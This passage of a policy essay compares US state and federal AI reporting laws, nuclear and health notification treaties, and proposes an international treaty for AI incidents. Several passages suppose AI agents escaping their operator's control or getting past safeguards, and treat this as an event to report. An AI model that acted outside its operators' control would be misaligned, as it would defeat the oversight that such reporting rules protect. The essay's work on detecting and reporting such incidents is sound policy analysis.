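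President Trump then tried an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. It tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* identifies Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding as the two main sources of pressure on the states. The order also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, although the Commission's power over AI models is doubtful.

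A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. It could argue that a state may not regulate business outside its borders, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The New York Law Journal (2025) called it an open question whether such lawsuits against AI laws are viable.

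In a March 2026 legislative framework, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a national standard that would displace state laws burdening AI development. States would keep general powers, such as protecting children and prosecuting fraud.

State politicians reply that the federal government has offered nothing to replace their laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said in February that it was absurd for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too. He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. The Springfield Business Journal reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' law on 6 July, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

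OpenAI has supported compatible state laws as a substitute for a federal one, which would give it fairly uniform rules without waiting for Congress. The company's request in August that California strengthen SB 53 is consistent with this position.

One argument for federal pre-emption is that only Congress can protect a report in every American court. California can promise not to use a report against a company, but it can't stop Texas from doing so. A federal office would also see every company's reports together and could compare them with secret intelligence. This is a better case than the usual one, that state laws form a patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert, describes New York's shorter reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's law, but a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline.

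California accepted part of the argument against a patchwork of rules when it passed SB 53, which overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The case against pre-emption is that it could remove the only binding duties in the country and replace them with weaker ones or nothing. States have also acted faster than Congress. California proposed changes to its law within months of the Hugging Face attack, while the federal bills remained in committee. Even a national copy of SB 53 could do harm if it stopped states from going further. ARI thinks SB 53 would be too weak as a federal law and wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal safety standards.

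A federal minimum that states can exceed answers most of these objections. Congress could also pre-empt duplicate filing while leaving the rest of state law in place. Developers would file one federal report, the affected states would immediately receive a copy, and no state could require a second report of the same facts. States could still require reports of events that the federal law does not cover.

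The elections of 3 November 2026 did not settle the dispute. Congress had not displaced the state laws by early December, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress's term begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a federal law before then will need his signature or two-thirds of both houses.

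The state laws may grow less alike. Wiener predicted in February that audits could return to California's law under the next governor, who takes office in January. However, SB 53 slightly favors alignment, because the state's yearly recommendations on the act's definitions must align with federal definitions as far as the act's purposes allow.

### The nuclear notification convention

No American law can make another country's government send a warning, so warnings between countries depend on agreements. The closest model for AI comes from the Chernobyl disaster. A reactor exploded there early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told no other country. Two days later, contamination that workers had picked up outside set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials ruled out their own plants and asked the Soviet government,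 which admitted the accident that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. It works as follows:

1. An accident at a civilian reactor or similar facility releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety.
2. The country where it happened must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the notice on.
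3. It gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then the details others need to protect people, such as the size of the release and the weather.
4. It sends updates and answers other countries' questions.

Each country names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention has no inspectors or fines, and each government decides for itself whether a radioactive release could matter to its neighbours.

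The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a mixed record. Japan informed the IAEA about the Fukushima accident on the day it began in March 2011, but later information came so slowly that the agency's head flew to Tokyo a week afterwards to ask for more. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. An international group of scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

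### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and give the World Health Organization (WHO) more power than the IAEA has under the convention. Before 2007 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments rewrote them after China took about three months to report the first cases of SARS, a new respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003.

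Under the current rules, national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They use a decision instrument with four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, are always notifiable, even if there is only one case.

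The WHO can use unofficial sources, such as press reports and messages from doctors, without waiting for a government to notify it. It can ask the country concerned to verify the information, and the country then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share the information with other governments when the danger justifies it.

The WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website and from a disease-tracking service. It asked China for information on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the sequence was not public until 11 January. The WHO could ask questions early because it had other sources, but it could not make China answer fully.

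Countries withhold warnings partly because others punish them for giving one. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days, Britain, the United States and the EU had restricted travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations require such restrictions to be no stricter than the danger warrants, but nobody can enforce that. Governments also fear embarrassment, and local officials may hide bad news from their national government.

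### What exists for AI

| Arrangement | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Gives the two governments a way to contact each other about AI incidents | Any known duty to use it |
| OECD reporting framework | Offers a common format for describing AI incidents | Any duty to file a report |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Require reports to Chinese authorities within hours | Any duty to tell other countries |
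| Network of AI safety institutes | Lets government testers compare methods and test models together | China's membership, and any duty to report incidents |

The United States announced the channel with China in September 2026. Neither government appears to have publicly reported using it, although both might keep such a call secret. Earlier hotlines between them have failed when relations were tense. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

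The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published its common reporting framework in February 2025. No country has to use the framework, but anyone who does must complete seven of its 29 items. The OECD also distinguishes an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which plausibly could. A treaty could use the definition of a hazard as a starting point for defining near misses.

China's rules took effect in November 2025 and cover serious cybersecurity incidents in general. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other companies have four, far less time than any of the American AI laws allow. But seriousness depends largely on the damage done, such as the amount of personal data leaked or money lost, so the rules probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that escaped but did little damage.

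Ten governments, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests of models, and in December 2025 it changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation rather than safety. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh find that cross-border exchange of risk information, and exercises to practise it, are among the most evident gaps in how countries prepare for AI risks. A conference organisation based in China published their report, and one of the report's two leaders works at Cambridge, so at least some experts in both China and the West want this kind of exchange.

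### What a treaty would need

A treaty on AI incidents would first need a trigger that governments can apply without proving that a catastrophe was likely. The four health questions could become:

- Did a model act outside its operator's control, or did someone steal the weights of an unreleased model?
- Has the danger reached another country, or could it?
- Could other companies' models or safeguards have the same weakness?
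- Is the danger still uncontained?

Answering yes to two of the test's questions would require notice within 24 hours. The June breach of Australia's Medicare portal would have qualified on the first two. The test is fairly broad, but if five companies together produced eight reportable events a week and half of them met it, other governments would receive only four notices a week.

The American government could not have warned Australia, however, because OpenAI did not find the breach until August and even then had no clear federal duty to report it. When the nuclear convention works, it is because plants must first tell their own regulators. An AI treaty should therefore require each member to have a domestic reporting law and a duty to detect incidents. In the United States, the state offices would also have to forward reports quickly to the federal government.

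The treaty body would need a right like the WHO's to use unofficial sources. Radioactive clouds can reveal a nuclear accident that a government hides, but data centres emit nothing comparable. However, the victim of an AI attack has logs of the intrusion. The treaty body could send technical details from those logs to every member and ask whether any developer recognised them, with a reply due within 24 hours.

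Governments would also need a reason to answer honestly. The treaty could limit when members may block a country's AI products over an incident it reported, though the Omicron case shows that such a promise may not hold. Help may be a better incentive. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention on the same day as a second convention on assistance after an accident. An AI version of the second could provide early access to fixes and send experts who understand the attack.

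Secrecy is a harder problem. An account of how an agent escaped could help a hostile government attack the same safeguards, so notices should describe the danger and the defence but leave out the method of escape where possible. Members would probably exempt military models, as the nuclear convention exempts weapons, even though some of the most dangerous models may be military.

Mehta suggests a lighter arrangement modelled on banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that each country applies through its own regulators. AI authorities could adopt a shared reporting format, recognise one another's procedures and review the format at least once a year. This would not require a treaty, which in the United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But countries could ignore the arrangement more easily than a treaty, and it would leave out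 China unless China chose to join.

Governments can draft an agreement before they are ready to sign it. Negotiators finished the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident quickly, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before Chernobyl.
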